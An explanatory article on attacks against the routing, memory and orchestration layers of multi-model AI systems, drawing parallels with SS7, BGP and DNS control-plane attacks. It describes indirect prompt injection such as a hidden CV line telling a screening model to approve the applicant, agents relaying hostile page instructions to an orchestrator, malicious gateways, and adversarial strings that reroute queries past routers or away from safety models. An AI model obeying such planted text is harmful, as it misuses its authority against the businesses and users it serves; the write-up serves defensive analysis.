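# Attacks on the routing and orchestration layers of multi-model AI systems

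## How a multi-model system decides what runs next

A multi-model AI system uses several language models to answer requests, and usually adds a memory store and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The system must decide which model answers each request, what to recall from earlier sessions and which component acts next. Ordinary software makes some of these decisions and language models make others. Many of them depend on text that strangers wrote, and a person who can influence the text can sometimes influence the decision. Attacks on these decisions can work even when each model resists manipulation on its own, as Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov found in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025).

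### Why systems combine models

Businesses usually route queries among models to save money. Large models cost more per query, and small ones handle most routine work well enough, so a business that sends everything to its best model pays for ability it rarely needs. In one case, the software company Palantir cut computing costs by 97% by moving a task from GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, according to 潘 in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a 2026 Chinese-language article about companies' AI bills. On its own benchmark, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found that automatic model choice cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but had a success rate ten points lower, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Both companies sell routing technology. So does Martian, whose founder cautions, according to 潘, that good benchmark scores do not always carry over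 into real use.

Speed and specialisation matter too. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) treats the choice of model as a trade-off between quality, delay and cost. In tests, a system built by the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI sent mathematics mostly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and science to Google's Gemini, because it rated each model best in that field. Using several models can also simplify maintenance, since engineers can upgrade one at a time without retraining everything. More than 70% of organisations now use three or more models, according to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from the monitoring company's customers.

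OpenAI brought automatic model choice to a mass audience in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a set of cheaper and stronger models with software choosing between them. Users complained of uneven answers and of losing models they liked. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for pro users and said it had fixed faults in the routing, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. That December, it stopped automatically switching free users and Go subscribers to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI still uses automatic choice in its personal assistants, called Dots, which remember what a user is working on and pick their own models, even switching within a task, as Sood (2026) described in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*.

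### Routers, gateways, memory and orchestrators

A model router reads each query and chooses which model will answer it. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) examines a design in which a small classifier gives each query a complexity score. Queries that score below a threshold go to a cheap model, and the rest go to a stronger, more expensive one. The business sets the threshold using a sample of its normal traffic, so that a chosen share of queries, say one in five, goes to the expensive model.

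*RouteJudge* (2026) describes other routers that match a query against previously evaluated examples. It also describes cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over only if that answer looks inadequate. Cloudflare's router scores a request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ notes that practitioners have questioned how accurate the stakes score remains over a long session. Their doubt seems fair, since a consequential step late in a task can arrive as a short, simple request.

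Some routing does not depend on the content of the request. TrueFoundry, another vendor, documents rules based on a fixed split of traffic, each server's health or its recent speed, as well as automatic routing based on what the request contains.

An API gateway is a service that relays requests and responses between an application and model providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), it authenticates the caller, selects a provider account and forwards the request. The application needs only a key for the gateway, which holds the provider keys. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models*, for instance, describes how customers can store their provider keys with the service instead of including them in each request. Developers also use gateways to control costs and to switch to a second provider when the first one fails.

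Some research papers call a gateway an "API router", which is confusing because a gateway doesn't have to choose a model. One product can be both a router and a gateway, as Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) shows. The distinction still matters for security, because a router only needs to read the query, whereas a gateway handles all traffic in both directions, including the model's reply.

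Long-term memory consists of records that a system saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes it from the current conversation and from stores that last for a single session. To retrieve records, software commonly converts each record and the new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the records whose numbers are closest to the message's. It adds the text of those records to the model's input beside the new message. The system therefore decides what to save and later, perhaps after weeks, what to recall.

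An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. In a system with several agents, an orchestrator plans the task and decides which agent or tool acts next. In the simplest systems, the designer fixes the order in advance. More adaptive systems use a central orchestrator, often a language model, that reads each agent's report before choosing the next agent. If the web-reading agent reports a missing page, the orchestrator can send it to another page. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the content that agents produce from their status reports, error messages and progress updates, which the paper calls metadata. Because the orchestrator uses metadata to choose the next step, a false error message can do more damage than a false fact in the content.

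### Two planes that blur

*The Programmable Data Plane* (2021), by Michel, Bifulco and colleagues, explains that a network device has a control plane, which sets policy, such as where to forward a packet of data, and a data plane, which carries out that policy at high speed. Shafran and colleagues borrowed the term "control plane" for AI. In a multi-model system, the control plane decides where content goes and what runs next, and the data plane carries or processes that content. The system has control-plane integrity if hostile input cannot subvert its routing and orchestration decisions.

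The comparison is useful, but it makes AI systems look more secure than they are. A conventional network device matches fields in a packet's header against rules supplied by the control plane. It doesn't need to interpret the message inside or act on it. Attackers have still poisoned network control planes, but they had to get false control information accepted as genuine. A model router that scores queries has no header to check, so it bases its choice on the text of the query, which the user wrote.

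An orchestrator built on a language model makes the control and data planes even harder to separate. It receives the developer's instructions, a customer's message, recalled records and the words of a web page as one stream of text. The developer can label each part, but the labels are also text, and the model's training to follow them can fail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the underlying technology as one that "inherently does not distinguish" between instruction and data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how phone companies removed a similar weakness from old telephone networks by moving commands to a channel separate from callers' voices, but current language models have no such second channel.

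How much the blurring matters depends on what makes the decision. A rule that splits traffic by fixed weights is unaffected by how a query is worded. Wording can fool a classifier, but a classifier returns only a score, so the attacker can change which model runs and nothing else. A language model that chooses among tools can call for any action the system permits. Some developers now use a language model even when the only decision is which model to run. 潘 describes an engineer at Arcee AI who gives the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash a list of models and has it pick the best one for a prompt.

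The choice of model can affect safety. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun testing a safety router that could move sensitive or emotional conversations, message by message, to a model designed to handle them with extra care (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). Anyone able to steer such a router could keep a conversation away from that model.

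### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. An applicant adds a line to a CV, perhaps in white type on a white page, that tells the screening system to approve the CV for interview. A human reader doesn't see the line, but the model reads it with everything else and may follow it as an instruction. This example comes from the news site The Record. The technique is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf, instead of typing them into the system. The user here is the recruiter, who has done nothing unusual.

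The same CV illustrates what is known in computer security as a confused deputy, a trusted component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The applicant has no authority to put anyone on the interview list, but the screening system does, and the hidden line gets the system to use it for the applicant. Triedman and colleagues, who credit the term to a 1988 paper by Hardy, show that the problem recurs inside systems with several agents. An agent reads a hostile page and repeats the page's demands in its report, and the orchestrator then treats them as output from a trusted part of the system.

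The NCSC recommends that designers treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a form of code injection. A programmer can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field, by correctly using a database's separate inputs for commands and values. An official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* says prompt injection may never have such a complete remedy. If so, designers should assume that the deputy will sometimes be confused, and should decide beforehand how much authority it can misuse.

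### A support assistant and its control decisions

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen appliances and runs a customer-support assistant. A router sends simple questions to a cheap model and harder ones to a strong model. A memory store keeps notes about customers and about how staff solved earlier problems. The orchestrator, a language model, directs two agents. The web-reading agent looks up manuals and courier pages, and the code-running agent calculates refunds and opens files that customers attach. All calls to the models pass through a gateway that another company operates.

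A customer writes that a blender has failed after eleven months and asks for a refund. The router scores the message and picks the strong model. The memory store returns a note about the customer's extended warranty. The orchestrator sends the web-reading agent to the manufacturer's warranty page, receives the agent's summary and has the code-running agent calculate the refund. The strong model drafts a reply, and the system saves a note for next time. Even this routine exchange involves most of the decisions described below.

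| Control decision | Outside text that can reach it | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | The customer's message; also recalled notes and web text, if the router scores the whole prompt | An inflated bill, or a weak answer to a question about a gas leak |
| What to save in memory | The customer's message, attached files, summaries of web pages | A false note that affects later sessions, perhaps with other customers |
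| Which notes to recall | The customer's message and the wording of the saved notes | Wrong warranty terms, or one customer's details in another's answer |
| Which agent acts next | The customer's message, recalled notes, and agents' reports with whatever they repeat from pages and files | The code-running agent starts work that nobody requested |
| Which page the web-reading agent opens | Links in messages, notes, search results and other pages | Hostile text enters the system, or customer data leaves it |
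| What code the code-running agent runs | Attached files, web text, and model replies as the gateway delivers them | Hostile code runs with the shop's access to orders and files |
| Whether the task is finished and a refund is due | The customer's claims and the agents' reports | The shop pays without grounds, or the agents loop and run up charges |
| Which provider receives the request | The request itself, if the gateway routes by content; the gateway operator's settings | Private conversations go to a company the shop never chose |

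Drawing up such a table is the first step of any protection work, because a shop cannot guard a decision it does not know the system makes. The middle column takes the most effort, since someone has to trace each decision's inputs back to text that either the shop wrote or an outsider could have written. Inputs that look internal also need tracing, because an agent's report may include outside text the agent read, and a saved note may contain facts an outsider supplied. In the example, only one agent opens web pages, but text from those pages can reach the inputs to nearly every decision in the table.

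Chu gives a further reason to organise the work by component rather than by attack name. Two attacks with the same name may need defences in different places. Chu also proves that a defence that monitors only one layer of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof is short because the definition of the layers assumes most of what it needs, but the practical point is sound. For example, a filter on customers' messages does not check text that the web-reading agent brings in.

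The shop can also use the finished table to set priorities. It would probably begin with the row on running code, where one mistake exposes everything the agent can reach. It may also find that other decisions use text for no good reason. The choice of provider, for example, could depend on price and server health alone.

### Where the attacker stands

The user types directly into the assistant. In the shop's case, the user can be any customer, including one who opened an account this morning. Shafran and colleagues assume an attacker who controls part of the text that reaches the router and wants either to drive up the application's costs or to get the strong model's answers at the cheap model's price. The shop has ordinary remedies against such a person, such as spending limits and closing the account.

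An attacker can also plant text in a web page, product review or document that the system reads, and may never contact the shop. An innocent customer's question later brings the text into the system, so closing that customer's account would punish the victim. In the experiments of *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), an attacker only had to alter a document in an agent's knowledge base and wait for the agent to process it. Chu argues that most agent systems worsen the problem by giving material from the environment a high level of trust, although it deserves less than the words of the developer, the deploying business or the user. The same person can be both a user and a source of this material, as when a customer writes reviews.

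The shop's gateway can read requests and replies in plain text, and it can change a reply after the model has written it and before the code-running agent acts on it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) therefore treats the gateway as a security boundary, and cites work by Liu and colleagues that found malicious gateways already in operation. Training a model to resist hostile instructions does not prevent this attack, because the alteration happens outside the model. An intruder who breaks into an honest company's gateway gains the same access as a dishonest operator.

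## What happened when network control planes were poisoned

Telephone companies and internet operators faced hostile messages in their control systems decades before multi-model AI systems existed. Public records give the times of many of the attacks to the minute and describe the repairs, several of which fixed one weakness but left a related one open.

### Telephone tones and SS7

In the 1960s, telephone switches took their commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Schneier on Security recounts that anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call without paying. The phone hacker John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Others imitated the tones that signalled falling coins or those used by repair equipment. AT&T sometimes changed its tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret, but none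 of this could end the problem because callers and the company's equipment used the same channel.

The lasting repair was Signalling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s and carried commands on a separate channel that callers could not reach. Its designers expected a small group of established carriers that knew one another, so a network would act on a well-formed command from any member, without proof of who had sent it or whether that company had any business with the subscriber. Membership later grew to hundreds of operators around the world, and some sold access to outsiders. In December 2014 the researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl showed at a hacker conference in Hamburg that someone with SS7 access could track phones and intercept calls and texts in other countries. In January 2017 thieves who already had the bank passwords of some German customers used SS7 to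 redirect the customers' texts, including one-time codes from the banks, and took money from the accounts. The carrier O2-Telefónica confirmed the attack to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

Operators have since installed filters at the edges of their networks that discard kinds of command that should never arrive from abroad. Some also check whether a subscriber could plausibly have travelled to the location given in a message. The filters help, but they have to infer whether a message is legitimate because it carries no proof of who sent it. Moving commands to a separate channel had kept callers from forging them, but without authentication, members of the network still could. The same could happen in an AI system that gives its orchestrator a private command channel, if every agent can write to that channel without proving its identity.

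### False routes on the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, which add their own numbers to the path and pass the announcement on. Within minutes, it can reach the whole world. If two announcements cover the same address, routers use the one for the narrower block. If the blocks are the same, they apply other rules, such as preferring the shorter path. BGP itself cannot check whether a network holds the addresses it announces.

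On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to a range of 256 addresses that included YouTube's website. YouTube was announcing a route to a larger range of 1,024 that contained the same addresses. Routers prefer the route to the smaller range, so those that received both chose Pakistan Telecom's. PCCW Global, one of the companies connecting Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the internet, passed the route on to networks abroad. *YouTube Hijacking*, a report by RIPE NCC, the internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East, found that the false route had spread as far as it would within two minutes of the first announcement at 18:47 UTC.

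YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. It first announced the same block of 256 addresses, which recovered only part of the traffic because network routers had to choose between two equally specific routes. Eleven minutes later it announced two blocks of 128. Routers that received these preferred them to the Pakistani route, but only 21 of RIPE NCC's observation points recorded them, compared with 105 for the block of 256. The incident ended at 21:01, when PCCW Global, the third party best placed to stop the hijack, withdrew the false routes.

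Ten years later, attackers did on purpose what Pakistan Telecom had done by mistake. On 24 April 2018, from about 11:05 to 12:55 UTC, eNet, a provider in Ohio, announced five blocks of addresses belonging to Route 53, Amazon's service for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018) suggests that one of eNet's customers could have been the source of the announcements. They diverted DNS queries to impostor servers, which answered only those about myetherwallet.com, a site where people managed cryptocurrency, and gave the address of a fake copy hosted in Russia.

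DNS servers elsewhere then saved the false answer and repeated it to their users. Cloudflare's public DNS service did so in Chicago, Sydney and nine other cities. As a result, people whose internet provider had rejected the false route could still reach the fake site if their DNS server had accepted it. Browsers warned that the site's certificate was invalid, but some visitors clicked through. The thieves took about $150,000, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018).

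The usual defence is for a provider to list the addresses each customer may announce and filter out everything else. *What Happened?* (Siddiqui, 2018) reports that Hurricane Electric and three other networks passed on the false Amazon routes because they lacked such filters, while three large carriers, Level3, Cogent and NTT, had them. The monitoring company Dyn saw the false routes at only 15% of its measuring points, but that was enough for the theft to succeed.

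### DNS cache poisoning and the Kaminsky flaw

Most computers leave DNS lookups to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and saves it for later users. Each record has an expiry time set by the domain's owner. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets the resolver to accept a false answer, which it then returns to everyone who looks up that name until the record expires.

Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, an internet standard, list what a resolver checks before it accepts a reply. The reply must repeat the question, carry the same identifier, come from the address to which the question went, and arrive at the address and port from which it left. The first reply to meet these conditions wins. An attacker who cannot see the traffic has to guess whatever is not already known, and do so before the genuine reply arrives. The standard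 gives the chance of winning one such race as

chance = (D × F) / (N × P × I)

where D is the number of identical questions the resolver has waiting, F the number of forged replies that arrive in time, N the number of genuine servers for the domain, P the number of ports the resolver uses, and I the number of possible identifiers. Many resolvers in 2008 used a single port, so the identifier, one of 65,536 values, was almost the only secret. With one waiting question, 10,000 forged replies and the average of 2.5 servers, the attacker's chance was about 6%.

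Record lifetimes were supposed to limit how often an attacker could race the genuine reply. While a resolver holds a cached record, it sends no query for a forged reply to match, so an attacker who loses a race must wait for the record to expire. Long lifetimes therefore make poisoning harder, but they also preserve a false record for longer once it gets in. Short lifetimes remove false records sooner but give attackers more attempts. Hubert and van Mook calculated that an attacker with a modest connection could have an even chance of success within an hour if the records expired every five minutes.

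Another rule limits which records a resolver may accept from a reply. DNS servers often add records the resolver didn't request, such as the address of a mail server mentioned in the answer. A resolver that saved all of them would let the server for one domain plant false addresses for another. Hubert and van Mook therefore require the resolver to accept a record only from a server with authority over the record's name, and suggest a simple version in which it keeps only records within the domain it asked about.

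In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way around both protections. An attacker could make the resolver ask about a series of different names within one domain. Because each name was new, the resolver had no saved answer, and each question started another race. The forged replies also contained records for the same domain, which is why GCVE's *CVE-2008-1447*, a vulnerability database entry, uses the term "in-bailiwick referrals". These records satisfied the rule about a server's own names because the forger was posing as the server with authority over those names.

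A post to the NANOG operators' mailing list (2008) pointed out that Paul Vixie had described the underlying weakness in 1995, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix". In 2008 the industry moved quickly. According to a timeline from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, experts met at Microsoft on 31 March and nearly all DNS vendors released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky had planned to keep the details secret until 6 August, but another expert publicly guessed them on 21 July.

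The patches made resolvers choose a random port for each question. In the example above, choosing among 64,000 ports reduces the attacker's chance from 6% to about one in a million. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) said that this made attacks impractical but could not completely prevent them, and that some firewalls and other gateway devices rewrote port numbers in a way that undid the benefit. Random ports also don't help against someone who can read the question, as the attackers in the Amazon case could ten years later. ISC's *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), from the maker of the widely used DNS software BIND, called signed records "the only full solution".

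### False reports to a central controller

Software-defined networking, or SDN, moves many control decisions from individual devices to a central controller. Michel and colleagues describe how the controller keeps an inventory of the devices, turns the operator's general policies into detailed rules and installs the rules in each switch. The switches no longer run routing protocols. This is the network design here that most resembles an orchestrator with several agents, since the controller decides for all the switches and depends on reports for its picture of the network.

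*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) showed that an ordinary machine on a network could falsify the controller's picture of that network. Controllers inferred where each machine was from the packets it sent. An attacker who sent packets under a victim's address could make the controller record that the victim had moved and redirect the victim's traffic to the attacker. Controllers also mapped the links between switches by sending a discovery message out through one switch and noting which switch returned it. An attacker could forge or relay these messages to add a link that did not exist and draw traffic onto it. All the major controllers the researchers found on the market, including Floodlight and OpenDaylight, were vulnerable. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, not from an attack on a working network.

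The researchers' defence, TopoGuard, added signatures to the discovery messages and compared reports with other evidence. Before accepting that a machine had moved, it checked that the machine had disconnected from its old port and no longer answered there. It also rejected discovery messages from ports it had classified as connecting ordinary machines. Signatures alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can relay a genuine signed message from the wrong place. Skowyra, Xu and colleagues soon evaded the added checks by briefly disconnecting from a port, which made TopoGuard discard its classification of that port (*Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks*, 2018).

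### What a signature on a route proves

The main defence against false routes is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI. The registries that allocate internet addresses issue a certificate to each holder of addresses, and the holder uses it to sign a record called a Route Origin Authorisation. The record names a block of addresses, the network that may announce it and, optionally, the smallest part of the block that the network may announce separately. Other networks download the records, check the signatures and compare every incoming announcement with them.

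An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover its addresses but none match it, and "not found" if no record covers its addresses. Networks that enforce the check discard invalid announcements. They generally accept those marked "not found", because rejecting them would cut off contact with every network that has not yet published a record.

The check works well against mistakes. On 16 June 2026 the Indian carrier Rcom repeated Pakistan Telecom's error while carrying out a government order to block the messaging app Telegram. Madory reported in *When Local Blocks Go Global* (2026) that one of the main false routes reached only 1.6% of the observation points. This was probably because Telegram had published records for all its addresses and most international carriers discarded the invalid announcements. The false routes left India because the one company connecting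 Rcom to the wider internet, along with two other Indian networks, let them through.

An attacker can write another network's number at the start of the path. RPKI proves that the holder of an address block has authorised a particular network to announce it, but not that a given announcement came from that network. On 28 August 2026 an attacker used this gap against Softaculous, which sells software for managing web servers and rented its addresses from the German hosting company Hetzner. The false announcement covered 256 of Hetzner's addresses and gave Hetzner as the origin. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) explains that the check marked the route valid because Hetzner's RPKI record allowed announcements that narrow.

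The hijack continued on and off for 33 hours. At its height, about 72% of RIPE NCC's observation points preferred the attacker's route, according to Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026). The attacker also obtained a genuine certificate for the company's websites from Let's Encrypt, which issues one to anybody who can show control of a site. Let's Encrypt tests that control from several parts of the world to catch hijacks, but this route had spread so widely that enough of the tests reached the attacker's server for the attacker to pass. Customers' software therefore connected to that server to look for updates without triggering a warning. The software did not check updates for a signature, and a small number of servers received a malicious update.

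Madory argues that a stricter record would probably have broken this chain near the beginning. If Hetzner had authorised only the blocks it announced, the false route would have been invalid and would have spread less, and Let's Encrypt's tests could then have returned conflicting results. A signature on the update would have helped near the end of the chain, whatever route the file had taken. Attackers can also target people instead of records. APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports in *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) that a July 2025 hijack combined a technical attack with social engineering.

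BGPsec, an internet standard since 2017, protects the whole path. The originating network signs its announcement together with the number of the neighbour that will receive it. That neighbour adds its own signature and the number of the next network, and so on. A recipient can check the chain back to the origin. Hetzner had never signed an announcement addressed to the attacker, so the forgery of August 2026 would have failed the check.

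BGPsec does not prove that a network should have passed a route on, so an operator who leaks a route by mistake will still sign it. It also does not prove that traffic will follow the announced path, and it works only if every network on that path takes part. Networks must accept unsigned announcements as long as some of their neighbours send them, so an attacker can leave the signatures out, much as in downgrade attacks on encrypted connections.

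Operators have recently turned to a simpler measure, Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA), which, unlike BGPsec, needs no signatures on the announcements themselves. Each network signs a list of the companies that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, so other networks can recognise an implausible path. Hetzner's list would not have included the small hosting provider through which the false route arrived, so ASPA might have exposed the route.

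### What a signature on a DNS record proves

DNSSEC applies the same idea to names. The owner of a domain signs its records with a private key. The domain above it, such as .com for example.com, publishes a signed fingerprint of the corresponding public key, and the root of the DNS does the same for .com. A resolver that holds the root's public key can then check each signature from the root down to the record it asked for. The owner can also sign proof that a name does not exist, so an attacker cannot forge that answer for a name that does.

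A valid DNSSEC signature proves that the holder of the domain's key published the record and that nobody has changed it since. Guessing an identifier and a port, as in the Kaminsky attack, no longer helps an attacker. Cloudflare notes that DNSSEC could also have exposed the false answers in the Amazon case, since the impostor did not have the private key. This would have required the owner of the wallet site to sign its records and the resolvers to check them.

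DNSSEC does not prove that the machine at an address is the right one. The attackers of 2018 could have bypassed it by announcing a false route to the wallet site's own web server. If a thief takes over the account the owner uses to manage the domain, the false records will carry valid signatures. DNSSEC also doesn't show that a site is honest, because the operator of a fraudulent shop can sign its records correctly too.

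A signed record can also contain an honest mistake. North Korea's internet has just four address blocks, each of the usual minimum size, and a mistake in its first RPKI record for them cut the country off, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The signature showed who had issued the record, and networks that enforced the check acted on the error.

### Slow and uneven adoption

Among routes for IPv4, the older and still dominant kind of internet address, the share with an origin record did not pass half until 1 May 2024, according to Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). In early 2026, 60.3% of routes were valid, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). A July 2026 count put coverage at 67%, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026).

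A record protects its owner only if other networks check it, and many do not. Ipregistry cites measurements in which 12.3% of networks had full protection from the check and 36.2% did not check at all. Kentik, a network monitoring company, nevertheless finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because a few very large carriers pass on most routes and a false announcement that they discard has few other ways to spread. A network's protection therefore depends largely on which networks it connects to. Rcom's false routes, for example, still disrupted Telegram in several countries.

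Networks have barely begun to protect routing paths. BGPsec remains almost unused. The number of networks with an ASPA record rose during 2025 from 87 to 556, or about 0.5% of all networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Ipregistry puts the share at 2.54% for July 2026. The DNS root has had DNSSEC signatures since 2010 and nearly all top-level domains now have them, but only a small minority of the names under .com do.

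Incentives explain much of the delay. Networks that act first see little benefit from their work, because a record does little good until others check it, and there is little to check until others publish. The work is also risky, as the North Korean outage showed, while an operator who does nothing may go years without trouble. In a September 2026 post about the Softaculous hijack on the operators' mailing list of RIPE (2026), one contributor complained that no general tools exist for filtering customers' announcements, so many organisations update their lists by hand or accept everything "at least until the first major incident". In that hijack, neither of the networks that first carried the false route appears to have filtered it.

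Another problem with BGPsec was the amount of computation it required. Soon after the YouTube hijack, CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* warned that earlier proposals for signed routing might be too taxing for router processors. RPKI depends on servers that publish its records, and *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) found that operators run these servers in very different ways, some of which put the records' availability at risk. A network that cannot obtain current records loses the basis for rejecting a false route.

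Incidents have often done more than warnings to get networks to publish route records. Twitter published records for all its routes after an internet provider in Myanmar hijacked some of them in February 2021. When a Russian network made the same mistake a year later, the records greatly limited the damage, according to Madory. Coverage can also rise quickly once an authority decides on it. China's national registry published records for the country's main internet providers between April and July 2026, and Kentik reports that coverage rose from 4% to 81%, so publishing the records had evidently not been the main difficulty.

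A business that runs its own multi-model system can require authentication between all its own components at once, without waiting for thousands of competitors to adopt it. It loses this advantage where the system depends on outside gateways, tool publishers and other companies' agents.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

In a 2024 essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier groups prompt injection with the whistled tones, SQL injection and the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends so much data that some of it ends up as commands. He expects defences for language models to remain as piecemeal as AT&T's changes of tone, because developers can block each known attack but not the whole class. The SS7 remedy of separating data from commands is also hard to copy, because language models are useful partly because they change what they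 do in response to what they read. Schneier thinks a researcher will someday find a way to separate the two. Until then, he suggests using narrower systems where they are enough, such as software that can only read number plates for a traffic camera.

Shafran and colleagues made the borrowed idea of a control plane precise. Their definition of control-plane integrity begins with a policy about where requests may go. For a system with a cheap and a strong model, the policy might be that the strong model answers at most a fraction ε of q queries:

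(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / q ≤ ε

where each s is 1 if the strong model answered that query and 0 if the cheap one did. An attacker violates control-plane integrity by finding inputs that break the policy. Whether the answers are good or bad does not matter, just as a hijacked route is still hijacked if every packet arrives intact. This part of the comparison is useful in practice, because the owner of a system can write down such a policy and count violations without having to judge what any answer says.

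The comparison with networks is much weaker for defences that have to interpret a message. Network checks work on fixed fields, which a program can compare without interpreting meaning. The RPKI check compares a block of addresses, its size and a network number with a signed record, and the simple DNS rule compares the endings of two names. No similar test can establish that a web page about blender warranties contains only warranty information, because natural language can express the same instruction in countless ways.

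Signing the text does not solve this problem. If the kitchen shop's web-reading agent signed its reports, the orchestrator's software could confirm which agent had written them. But the agent could still copy a hostile page's instructions into a report and sign it without detecting the attack, and the orchestrator would have to read that report to do its work.

Network defences are better suited to the parts of an AI system that have fixed fields, such as an agent's identity, a gateway's address and the list of tools an agent may call. Ordinary software can compare these short, exact values with a signed record. Developers have begun to use these defences in signed agent directories and in systems that keep outside text away from control decisions.

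## Protecting the choice of model

A business that sets its router's threshold from normal traffic should stay within budget as long as customers keep sending similar queries. But anyone who learns to raise or lower a query's score can choose which model answers it. Researchers have done this to open-source routers and commercial services, in one case after spending less than a dollar on test queries.

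### From a score to a model

Shafran and colleagues describe the usual two-model router as a scoring function S and a threshold τ. For a query x, the rule is:

S(x) ≥ τ: the strong model answers

S(x) < τ: the weak model answers

Most of the experiments use four open-source routers from the RouteLLM project, each of which computes the score differently. The similarity router finds earlier queries that resemble the new one and checks which model's answers people preferred. The matrix-factorisation router represents queries and models as lists of numbers and learns which model suits which query. The BERT router uses a small, older language model to predict which model will answer better, and the LLM router uses a version of Llama-3-8B to rate the query's difficulty.

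An owner who wants one query in five to reach the strong model takes a sample of 1,000 normal queries and sets τ at the 200th-highest score. Even without an attacker, this threshold can send the wrong share of queries to the strong model. Shafran and colleagues first set thresholds to send it half of all queries, using questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Those thresholds sent it about 98% of school mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions, so the researchers had to set new thresholds for each kind of question.

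The threshold makes the owner's policy, that at most a fraction ε of queries reach the strong model, likely to hold on typical traffic. It does not enforce a spending limit, because the rule does not count how many queries have already gone to the strong model. Control-plane integrity requires the policy to hold on hostile traffic as well.

Shafran and colleagues define an easier and a harder way to attack the choice of model. In the easier version, the attacker may send anything, because only the routing matters. In the harder version, which their experiments test, the attacker starts with real questions and must alter them without spoiling the strong model's answers. An attack that alters an input so that the router picks the model the attacker wants is called a rerouting attack. It differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.

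### What attackers want from a router

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts rerouting attacks by purpose. An attacker may want to raise the victim's costs by sending easy questions to the expensive model. The attacker can also profit. Shafran and colleagues point out that if an application charges X per query and direct access to the strong model costs a larger sum, Y, the attacker saves Y − X on every query that reaches the strong model.

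Another attacker may want to lower quality by sending hard questions to the weak model. Users have little reason to do this to themselves, so Zhang and colleagues assume a middleman who adds text to honest users' queries. An encrypted connection keeps most outsiders from altering queries, but a malicious gateway still could.

Finally, a user who wants a harmful answer may try to reach a model with weaker safeguards. Here the attacker wants the cheap model, so a defence that sends every suspicious query to that model would help the attacker.

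### Raising the bill

Shafran and colleagues used software to search for short strings of unrelated words and symbols that raise a router's score. An attacker puts one of these strings in front of a question, and the same string works on many questions. They made ten strings for each RouteLLM router and tested them on 72 open-ended questions, 100 exam questions and 100 mathematics problems. They had set the thresholds to send about half the queries to each model.

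When the attacker could compute the target router's own scores, the strings redirected an average of 94% of the weak model's intended queries to the strong model. The lowest rate for any combination of router and question type was 73%. The average was about 70% when the attacker had to develop the strings on a different router. Making a string took roughly half an hour or less on a single graphics processor.

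The strings rarely harmed the answers. Scores on the mathematics problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because more of the problems reached the better model. The answering models were much harder to mislead than the routers. They mostly ignored the odd text, and a few remarked on it before answering the question.

In late 2024, the researchers tried all 40 strings on commercial services without knowing how their routers worked:

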